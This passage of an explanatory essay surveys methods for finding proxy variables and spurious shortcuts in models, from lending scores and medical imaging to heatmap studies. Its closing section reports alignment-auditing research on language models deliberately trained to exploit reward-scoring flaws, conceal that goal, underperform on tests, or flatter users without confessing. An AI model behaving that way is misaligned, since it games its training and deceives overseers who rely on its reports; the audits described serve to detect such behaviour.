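Here u is the suspect step, x is the applicant and x′ is the random person. Their program checks every step of a model and reports those for which d and ι both exceed chosen thresholds.

They tried it on about 48,000 census records, treating a prediction of high income as a loan approval. They deleted gender and trained a decision tree. The tree split first on relationship status, whose values in these data include "husband" and "wife".

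The program needs access to the model's workings, and the test data must record the attribute that the model is not supposed to use. Datta and colleagues proved that a definition based only on inputs and outputs can't meet four reasonable requirements at once, because rewriting the model as a single function can make a surrogate cancel out. Their definition therefore depends on how the developer has written the model, so someone who wanted to evade the program could write the model differently.

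### A lender's score

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapt the definition to linear models, Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ. The order of the terms in a sum is arbitrary, so they allow a "step" to contain any fraction of each term. They call this a component:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

The association of a component is its squared correlation with the hidden attribute, and its influence is its variance relative to that of the output:

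Asc(P, Z) = Cov(P, Z)² / [Var(P) × Var(Z)]

Infl(P) = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ)

In an invented example, a lender has deleted ethnicity from its records and scores applicants as 4 × income + 3 × area. There are two ethnic groups of equal size and two areas, coded +1 and −1. 90% of one group lives in the first area, and 90% of the other group lives in the second. Income is measured in standard deviations, and the groups' average incomes differ by 0.6. The areas differ in income only because the groups do.

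| Part of the score | Association with ethnicity | Influence | Gap between the groups' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income term | 0.09 | 0.52 | 2.4 points |
| Area term | 0.64 | 0.29 | 4.8 points |
| Area term plus a ninth of the income term | 0.65 | 0.32 | 5.1 points |
| Whole score | 0.42 | 1.00 | 7.2 points |

Income influences the score more than area does, but area accounts for two thirds of the gap between the groups. Fractions matter because, as the third row shows, area plus a little of the income term is a slightly better stand-in for ethnicity than area alone.

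With thresholds of 0.5 for association and 0.1 for influence, the area term is a proxy and the income term is not. Yeom and colleagues advise against thresholds much above 0.05, because an association of 0.05 already corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. By that standard the income term is a proxy too, and the lender has to explain why it should be allowed.

Suppose the lender now sets the area's weight to zero but keeps the postal code on file. Anyone with the file can still guess an applicant's ethnicity correctly 90% of the time, but the lender no longer uses the area to calculate the score.

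Real models have too many possible components to check by hand, so Yeom and colleagues turned the search into an optimisation problem that took less than a second to solve on their data. They first examined a list on which the Chicago police scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They had no access to the police's model, so they fitted a linear model to imitate it, which explained about 80% of the variation in the scores. This model contained only weak proxies for race, as components with an association with race of at least 0.05 had an influence on its output below 0.01.

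Their other model predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs, after they removed every direct measure of race. They found a component, made from 58 of the inputs, that had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. The best single input had an association of only 0.73. Someone who checks a model one input at a time, for example by reading the curves of an additive model, could therefore approve every input and still miss a strong proxy made from many of them.

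### Reading race from an X-ray

Stand-ins are harder to find in images than in a table of inputs, where one can at least list the candidates. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task radiologists generally believe to be impossible. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from datasets they weren't trained on, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

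The researchers then looked for an intermediate variable that could explain this. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses predicted it with an AUC of at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, far below the networks. The signal was also spread across the image. In most cases a ninth of the X-ray worked almost as well as the whole, so there is no obvious way for a developer to crop the signal out, as they could a hospital tag. Networks did better than chance even on images of 4 by 4 pixels.

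Results vary with the type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that predicted race from ultrasound videos of the heart. These networks were less accurate, did not carry over well to other institutions, and seemed to rely on known confounders. A network that appears to recognise race may be detecting some other difference between the groups at a particular hospital.

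Gichoya and colleagues concluded that their finding "creates an enormous risk for all model deployments in medical imaging". Because they had trained their networks to predict race, which is not what a diagnostic network is trained to do, they also tested a network trained to detect disease. They froze all its layers except the last, trained a new last layer to predict race, and found that the resulting network could predict it.

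Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argue that this does not show that the diagnosis depends on race. The new last layer has its own weights, so it can extract information that the original last layer ignores. A simple case shows how. Suppose the frozen layers produce two independent numbers of equal variance, x₁ and x₂. The disease score is x₁ + x₂, and race corresponds to x₁ − x₂. Then:

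Cov(x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) = Var(x₁) − Var(x₂) = 0

Race can be recovered perfectly from the two features, yet the disease score is uncorrelated with race because predicting race and predicting disease combine those features differently. Glocker and colleagues consider such a model potentially safe. They worry about models in which the two combinations are similar, so that solving one task partly solves the other.

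Earlier researchers had found that chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black patients as healthy more often than other patients. This disparity could come either from the models using race as a shortcut or from other differences between the patients. In one of Glocker and colleagues' two datasets, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than the others, and 33% of their scans showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 41% for white patients. When the researchers resampled the test cases to even out such differences, part of the disparity disappeared.

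According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), Glocker's group found about as much racial information in X-ray models for a single disease as in a network trained on everyday photographs. Training on diagnoses had therefore added little racial information, which suggests that these models rely on race only slightly, if at all. But *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* reports larger differences between racial groups in the features of one general-purpose "foundation" model for chest X-rays than in those of a model trained for a specific dataset.

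*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports more worrying results: networks for chest X-rays, eye scans and skin images contain information on age, race and sex, and this is linked to gaps in performance between groups. Such a link is better evidence that a network uses the information than merely being able to recover it, but the same patient differences could produce both the information and the gaps.

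A stronger test is to change how much a model encodes a demographic attribute and measure how its behavior changes. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes checking whether a model's fairness varies with how strongly it encodes the attribute. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) took the image features of chest X-ray foundation models and erased whatever a linear classifier could use to recover sex, race or age. The models' rates of declaring sick patients healthy then differed less between age groups.

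This suggests that something associated with age was affecting the diagnoses. It may not have been age itself, since erasing a direction in the features also erases anything else that lies along it. The result also provides little evidence about race. Together, these studies show that such models almost always contain demographic information, but the evidence that diagnoses depend on a patient's race remains weak.

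### Hip fractures and scanners

The evidence of reliance on surrogates is much stronger for one model. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of them showing a fracture, from a New York hospital group. They trained networks to predict the fracture and 19 other variables from the image alone. Five described the patient: age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall. The other 14 described how the hospital handled the case, including the scanner, the department, the technician, the date and the waiting times.

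The networks predicted all 19 variables better than chance. They identified the scanner model perfectly (an AUC of 1.00) and the manufacturer almost perfectly (0.98). They predicted whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79) about as well as they detected a fracture (0.78). Most of these variables were themselves associated with fractures. A model given the hospital variables but no image predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, well above that of the network given the image.

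To find out how the fracture network worked, the researchers changed the test cases without changing the network. They paired each fracture image with the most similar image without a fracture, matching on more and more variables. If both images in a pair came from the same kind of scanner, recognising the scanner could no longer help the network tell which one showed a fracture.

| How the cases without fractures were chosen | AUC of the fracture network |
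|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

After full matching, the network did no better than chance. Matching on age and sex alone had made almost no difference, so a developer who stopped there would have approved the network. Matching is also practical in some cases where editing images isn't. A developer can paste a tag onto a photograph, but nobody knows how to make an image from one scanner into one from another without changing anything else.

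The result may not apply to all fracture detectors. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a network that William Gale's team had trained on emergency patients in Australia, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer variables to match on, but the Australian network also had a better chance of learning what a fracture looks like, because it had twice as many training images and a higher share of them showed fractures. It also located the hip joint and cropped the image to it before examining the joint at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

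The New York network processed the whole image at 299 by 299 pixels. The researchers used features learned from everyday photographs and condensed them to ten numbers per X-ray. The scanner was the largest source of variation in those features, so fine cracks in the bone may have been lost before training began. A network that cannot detect a fracture will rely on whatever else predicts it.

Badgeley and colleagues think that such reliance matters less if the software makes the diagnosis alone, because the surrogates improve its predictions. It becomes a problem when a doctor combines the network's answer with what she already knows about the patient, because she may treat the two as separate evidence when the network has partly used the same facts. In a simulation, combining the image score with the patient variables as if they were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for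 a model that accounted for their overlap.

### When the target is the surrogate

All these tests look for surrogates among the inputs, but in the best-known case of surrogate-variable bias, the surrogate was the target variable. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. Patients with risk scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th percentile.

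The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the software used each patient's predicted cost for the following year as a stand-in for need. Race was not among the inputs.

The researchers had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

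The software did well at predicting cost, its target. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, jobs and childcare, as well as distrust and discrimination within the health system. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate the needs of people who get less care than they need.

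They then trained three models of their own on the same inputs, again without race, and changed only the target.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

The choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the prediction of cost less accurate. Doctors, who made the final decisions for most patients, corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if enrolment had been random among people with similar scores.

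According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

Reading the inputs alone would probably not have revealed the problem. The software used age, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, all sensible predictors of future cost. A search for proxies for race might have been falsely reassuring. Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile and white patients' at the 50th, so the software seemed to favour Black patients slightly. It should have favoured them much more, because they had 1.9 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 1.2. Both conditions for proxy use concern what a model contains, but the problem here was something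 the model had failed to learn.

A reader who started with the target, meaning what the model predicts, would have had a better chance of finding the bias. The programme was meant to help the sickest patients, but the software's documentation would have to list spending as the target. Anyone who noticed the mismatch could have asked which patients get ill without spending much. But answering that question required medical records, which the researchers used to establish the bias.

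### Comparing a score with the outcome

Inspection can be extended to the target by fitting two readable models instead of one. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, train one transparent model to imitate a risk score whose formula is secret. They train another on the same inputs to predict what actually happened to the people scored. Differences between the two show where the score departs from the outcomes. With additive models, one can compare them curve by curve:

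difference for input j = fⱼ(score model) − fⱼ(outcome model)

If living in a certain area adds 0.5 to the log-odds of default in the model of a lender's score, but only 0.1 in the model of actual defaults, the score gives the area more weight than the repayment records justify. The developer has to put both models on the same scale before comparing them, and the curves must be stable enough that the difference isn't just noise.

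Tan and colleagues applied the method to public data on the COMPAS scores, the Chicago police list, police stops in New York and LendingClub's loans. The method requires only a set of the secret model's scores, not access to the model itself. But if the score depends on an input that the auditor doesn't have, the imitation may assign that input's effect to others. They therefore devised a statistical test for missing inputs, which indicated that the public COMPAS data probably lack something important that the real tool uses.

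The same comparison might have helped with the health software, though nobody seems to have tried it. At the same level of illness, Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Surgery and specialist care would probably count for more in a model of the score than in a model of illness, and a doctor might have questioned that difference.

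The method depends on how well outcomes are recorded. A team that chose a surrogate target because the real one was unavailable has nothing to compare the surrogate with. In criminal justice, even the "real" outcome is usually a new arrest, which depends on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes.

### Which proxies are legitimate?

After finding a proxy, someone has to decide whether the model may keep it. Datta and colleagues leave this to a "normative oracle", in practice people making an ethical or legal judgement. When they trained a decision tree on Japanese credit applications without gender, the tree's first split was on whether the applicant was unemployed. Unemployment was associated with gender in those data, but they suggest that a lender could defend using it because it bears on whether someone can repay.

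Yeom and colleagues allow for justified proxies by letting the user declare one input exempt, for example because it directly causes the outcome. A proxy is then acceptable if it stops being one when the exempt input is removed, and if it is not much more strongly associated with the hidden attribute than that input is. In the Chicago model they exempted gang membership, a plausible cause of involvement in shootings, and no remaining component had an association with race above 0.033. Exempting an input did not work for the crime model, because its inputs overlapped so much that the others formed nearly as strong a proxy whichever one they exempted.

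Critics reply that a real connection with the outcome is not enough, because unfair treatment can shape both the input and the outcome. Yeom and colleagues mention previous convictions as an input that a policing model might reasonably use. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, warn that a nearly identical input, the number of previous offences, can reflect past racial bias in policing. Similarly, they argue that if employers discriminate against disabled people, those people will find it harder to repay loans, and a model that predicts repayment accurately will pass the discrimination on.

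Kusner and Loftus recognise that this objection, taken to its conclusion, would leave very little data to work with. They recommend building a causal model of how the data arose and estimating how much of each input is due to unfair treatment. But many causal models can fit the same data, so two people who disagree about whether a proxy is fair may simply build different ones.

Some disputes are easier because the surrogate is a poor measure of what it stands in for. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power, which required a high-school diploma for promotion. The rule held back Black employees, and the diploma had little to do with competence in the new jobs. Health cost is a harder case. Obermeyer and colleagues call it a reasonable choice because the programme was partly meant to save money, and cost does track illness within each group. It fails because the same cost corresponds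 to a different level of illness in each group.

The invented lender could check whether the area term predicts repayment among applicants with equal incomes, and whether it does so equally well in both ethnic groups. If the term fails either check, the lender has little reason to keep it. Income would probably pass both checks, but people would still disagree about using it. The lender can say that repayment depends on income, and a critic can say that the income gap of 0.6 standard deviations is the result of discrimination. Both may be right, and inspecting the model won't settle which argument should prevail.

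## Can inspection reveal a bias that nobody suspected?

Inspection can reveal a bias that nobody suspected, as it did in some of the cases described so far. Nobody had noticed the source tags on the horse pictures until a heatmap highlighted them, and researchers on the 1990s pneumonia project had missed the chest-pain pattern. These cases don't show how often inspection fails, because nobody can count the biases that inspectors overlooked. To measure that, researchers plant an artefact in the data, train a model to rely on it, and see whether anyone finds it.

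### Huskies and wolves

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe the best-known experiment of this kind. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

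Twenty-seven graduate students, who had all taken a course in machine learning, saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier had mislabelled a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, which marked the regions that counted most towards each prediction, and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

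| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations doubled the number of students who noticed the problem, but it was an easy one, and twelve students had already worked it out from the pictures alone. Snow is large, visible and familiar, and most of the wolf pictures contained it. Asking the students the same questions twice may also have hinted that there was something to find, and no comparison group answered twice without seeing explanations. The students also never saw a sound classifier, so we can't tell from the experiment how many would have wrongly blamed the background.

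The same paper describes an artefact that nobody had planted. A classifier sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had published classifiers for this dataset without realising that they would not work elsewhere. People in an earlier study had missed the problem even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes.

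Ribeiro and colleagues then trained a second classifier on messages from which they had removed many of these words. It scored lower than the original on held-out messages (88.6%) but higher on web pages about religion (69.0% against 57.3%). Online workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, and most picked the one that did better on the web pages. Choosing by held-out score would have meant picking the other. Still, choosing between two models is easier than judging one model alone, and a word like "Posting" is easier to recognise as irrelevant than a patch of pixels.

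### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set a harder test in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. They trained networks on knee X-rays, on photographs of ten dog breeds, and on hand X-rays that the network had to sort into five stages of bone development. In each dataset, they added an artefact to the images of one class only, either a tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the affected class was children before puberty.

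To confirm what a network had learned, they took images without the artefact that the network did not assign to the affected class, and added the artefact to them:

spurious score = share of these images that the network now assigns to the affected class

A network counted as "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and as "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three artefacts and every class. The researchers therefore knew which networks were faulty, which is rarely possible with real data.

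They tested four heatmap methods using three measures. Each measure compares two heatmaps and gives a higher number the more alike they look.

- Known-artefact detection compares the faulty network's heatmap of an image that contains the artefact with an ideal heatmap that marks only the artefact. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern compares the heatmaps of the faulty and normal networks on an image without the artefact. A high value means that the faulty network looks normal.
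- False alarm compares the two networks' heatmaps on an image with the artefact. A high value means that the normal network looks faulty.

On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

| Artefact and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
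| Tag, known-artefact detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known-artefact detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

When an image contains a tag, the faulty network's heatmaps highlight it fairly well. For blur, they fail even when the image is blurred. Heatmaps also tend to highlight the tag when the network ignores it. On tagged images, the normal network's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal heatmap for the faulty network.

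Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern figures that heatmaps do not alert anyone to an unknown tag. On their own scale, the figures support this only for Guided Backprop, which scored 0.75. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which counts as weak similarity. With these methods, the faulty and normal networks produced rather different heatmaps even for images without a tag, and under this measure that difference should have counted as a warning.

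Adebayo and colleagues may still be right in their conclusion, because the engineer in their example has only one network and no matching normal one to compare it with. Two normal networks with different random starting points might produce heatmaps that differ just as much. The researchers give no figure for such a pair, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the tag.

Concept vectors, which test a network for a concept that the inspector defines with example pictures, had a clearer limit. They detected the tag and the stripes only when the researchers tested those as concepts, and they struggled with blur even then. A radiologist had also marked the wrist, finger joints and other regions that doctors use to judge bone age, but the scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between faulty and normal networks. When software cut the images into segments to use as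 concepts, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

The last method they tested ranks training images by how much they influenced a prediction. It can expose the tag if the inspector starts from a tagged image and notices that the top-ranked training images have tags too. But someone who doesn't suspect the tag has no particular reason to start there.

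### What 200 people decided

The similarity figures don't show what people would do with the explanations, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only a randomly chosen group that the classifier might rely on artefacts. The table gives the median ratings.

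| What participants saw | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants clearly rejected the faulty classifier only when they both knew about possible artefacts and saw concept scores. Heatmaps did not lead people to reject it, even after a warning.

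The explanations still had some effect on people who had no warning. These people gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3 with any kind of explanation and 4 without, and the paper marks these differences as statistically significant. With heatmaps or concept scores, they still gave the normal classifier a 4, so these explanations did not make them suspicious of everything. The explanations made people hesitate, but a hesitant developer may still release the model.

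A difference of one point may not mean much here, because participants who had been warned but saw only predictions gave the faulty classifier a higher median than the normal one. Any effect of the warning should have been in the opposite direction.

### What a heatmap leaves out

One reason heatmaps fail is that they can only highlight what is in the picture. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, demonstrate this with a network that tells sheep from cows. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep, but not to the test pictures. The network learned to rely on the square, so it often classified test pictures of sheep as cows. They ran Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, on one of these mistakes, and it mostly highlighted the sheep. The network made this mistake because the square was missing, and a heatmap of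 the test picture cannot show that.

The square was still in the training pictures, so Bacha and George traced the prediction back to them. For each training picture, they calculated how similar its effect on the network's weights would be to that of the test picture:

S = cos(∇L(test picture), ∇L(training picture))

Here L is the network's error on a picture, and ∇L is the direction in weight space in which that error grows fastest. If S is high, a small change to the weights that reduces the error on one picture also reduces it on the other. The researchers then made a heatmap of the training picture, showing which of its pixels affect S most. The training pictures with the most influence on the misclassified sheep showed sheep with red squares, and the new heatmap highlighted the square. They also tested putting the square on a growing share of the training pictures. As the share grew,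 the network relied more on the square, and the method gave the square's pixels more weight.

This requires access to the training data, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not. Someone also has to look at the result and realise that a red square has nothing to do with sheep.

In practice, held-out pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures and contain the same artefacts. That gives the inspector a better chance than in the sheep experiment, but they still have to come across the right pictures. If a share q of the pictures contains the artefact and the inspector looks at n heatmaps chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one with the artefact is:

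1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The source tag was on about a fifth of the horse pictures, so an inspector who looked at ten random horse heatmaps would have an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. If an artefact were on 1% of pictures, that chance would be only about 10%, and the inspector would need to look at 230 heatmaps to raise it to 90%. Sorting heatmaps into groups, as SpRAy does, reduces this work but can still miss rare artefacts.

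Blur is hard to identify for a different reason. It covers the whole background, so even a perfect heatmap would show only that the background matters, and the inspector would probably think of scenery before sharpness. Ribeiro and colleagues had already pointed out a similar limit of LIME. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of image regions can explain why, because the colour is a property of the whole picture. The signs of race in X-rays would be just as hard to point to, because networks could detect them in almost any part of the image.

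### Can software see what people miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly to Adebayo and colleagues in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They tested whether explanations contain any trace of an artefact, even one that people can't see, by replacing the human inspector with a classifier that predicts whether an explanation came from a faulty network.

The researchers used two collections of computer-generated shapes, one flat and one three-dimensional, and planted a small square, a stripe or random noise as the artefact. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% is no better than guessing.

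| Kind of explanation | Flat: square | Flat: stripe | Flat: noise | 3D: square | 3D: stripe | 3D: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Influential training images | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Extracted concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

Every score is above 50%. The most surprising results came from images of three-dimensional shapes that neither contained the artefact nor belonged to the class it marked. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing suspicious in these heatmaps, but the classifier identified the faulty networks at least 98% of the time. This fits the low cause-for-concern figures for the hand X-rays, where the heatmaps of faulty and normal networks also differed on images without a tag.

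They also found a problem with the similarity measures. When they replaced the heatmaps with pure noise, the cause-for-concern measure was still 0.996, while their own score fell to about 51%, close to guessing. Adebayo and colleagues had reported almost no similarity between two images of random noise. The same number can therefore mean different things in different experiments, so a fixed scale from weak to high may not apply to all of them.

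None of this gives the engineer with the arthritis network a practical tool. The classifier succeeded after learning from 140 networks that the researchers had already labelled as faulty or normal, and the faulty ones all had the same artefact as the faulty ones in the test. To build such a classifier, the engineer would have to guess the artefact and train many networks with and without it. An engineer who can guess the artefact could instead add it to a few images and see whether the network's output changes.

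### Marking what should matter

It may be easier to mark what a model should use than to list everything it should not. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, take this approach with vision transformers, a type of network that cuts a picture into square patches called tokens. Their networks use 196 tokens per picture. They remove one token at a time and record how far the network's confidence in the correct class falls:

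Δₖ = confidence with all tokens − confidence without token k

They then compare the tokens inside a box that people have drawn around the object with those outside it. One index divides the average fall outside the box by the average fall inside. The other does the same with the largest falls:

M-TSI = largest Δ outside the box / largest Δ inside the box

If removing a background patch lowers the confidence by at most 0.3, and removing an object patch lowers it by at most 0.1, the index is 3. Anything above 1 means the most important patch lies outside the box. The network accepts a picture with a missing token, so the researchers don't have to fill the gap with black pixels, which can distort the results of other methods.

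They applied this to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using three networks with the same design but different training. On the 26,317 pictures that all three classified correctly, the average index was 0.64 for the network trained on labels. The other two were first trained without labels, and their averages were 0.35 for the one trained with a method called DINO and 0.68 for the one trained with a method called MAE. So the networks relied on surroundings to different degrees even when they all gave the right answer.

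The researchers found watermarks in the pictures with the highest index values, though nobody had planted any for the study. Nobody had to specify watermarks in advance, because the method only required that they lie outside the box. After looking through several hundred pictures with high values, the researchers also found other causes. Some boxes were wrong or incomplete. Some objects, such as ping-pong balls, were so small that the networks relied on the rest of the scene, and in sports pictures they often focused on the player. A high index therefore identifies pictures worth checking, but a person still has to decide whether there is a bias.

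Kang and colleagues also examined networks for classifying breast masses on mammograms and marked the breast as the relevant area. In some images, the influential tokens lay outside it, for example in chest fat. This is closer to the engineer's problem, because marking the breast doesn't require knowing which artefact to expect. But the index can't reveal a shortcut inside the marked area, such as a scanner's effect on the texture of the tissue. It may also miss an artefact that covers several tokens, because removing one token leaves the rest of the artefact in place.

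### Learning from the mistakes

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for a shortcut in the network's mistakes, using pictures that need ordinary class labels but no boxes. One of their tests uses Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the training pictures of waterbirds have a water background, and 95% of those of landbirds have a land background. A network that relies on the background will tend to misclassify a waterbird on land because the water is missing, even though the bird is plainly visible.

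The method has five steps:

1. Take the pictures that the network assigns to one class, cut them into patches, and record the activations in a late layer.
2. Break these activations down into a few recurring patterns, called concepts. Vitry and colleagues used ten per class for Waterbirds.
3. Collect the network's mistakes for that class, meaning members that it missed and other pictures that it wrongly included.
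4. For each mistake, move the activations a in the direction that would correct the answer, a′ = a − d∇L, where d is the size of the step and L is the error.
5. Score each concept by how consistently this step switches it on in the missed pictures and off in the wrongly included ones.

In formula form, the score is:

score = ½ × (net share of missed pictures where the concept switches on + net share of wrongly included pictures where it switches off)

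A concept that defines the class should change less, because a missed waterbird already has the features of a waterbird. Vitry and colleagues treat concepts that score above 0.55 as likely biases. On Waterbirds, the patches that most activated these concepts were on average more than 80% background. Software labelled the patches "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" and "sea" for waterbirds.

To check that the network used these concepts, the researchers switched them off and compared the result with switching off the same number of concepts at random. They also tried this with CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, on a network that recognises blond hair and had learned to associate it with women.

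| Dataset and measure | Original | Flagged concepts off | Random concepts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, overall accuracy | 82.1% | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA, overall accuracy | 95.3% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

The Waterbirds result is strong evidence that the method found something the network relied on. The CelebA result is weaker evidence, since the random comparison has a standard error of 17.9 points. The concepts flagged there correlated only weakly with gender, and the patches seemed to show the shape and length of hair instead. The network may be using hair length as a surrogate for gender, or the method may have missed most of what the network learned about gender because that information is spread across the face.

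The method never receives labels for the background or for gender, but the researchers knew about both biases in advance and used Waterbirds to help set the threshold of 0.55. The method also needs a classifier's mistakes to analyse. The biased sample contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier that relied on gender would have made no mistakes on it. When mistakes are scarce, Vitry and colleagues suggest using deliberately difficult test cases or data from elsewhere.

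### Blind audits of language models

Researchers who study language models have told inspectors even less about what to look for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its responses were scored and to conceal that objective. Four teams that did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also describes a later exercise in which auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

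People can take part in such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later audits therefore mostly use AI agents as inspectors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in 2025, describes an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, as well as behaviour that nobody had planted, including what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state in one of its Claude models.

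AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questions each model, then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any of them is right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which raised this to 58.0%, has another AI write many varied text openings for the model to continue outside the usual chat format.

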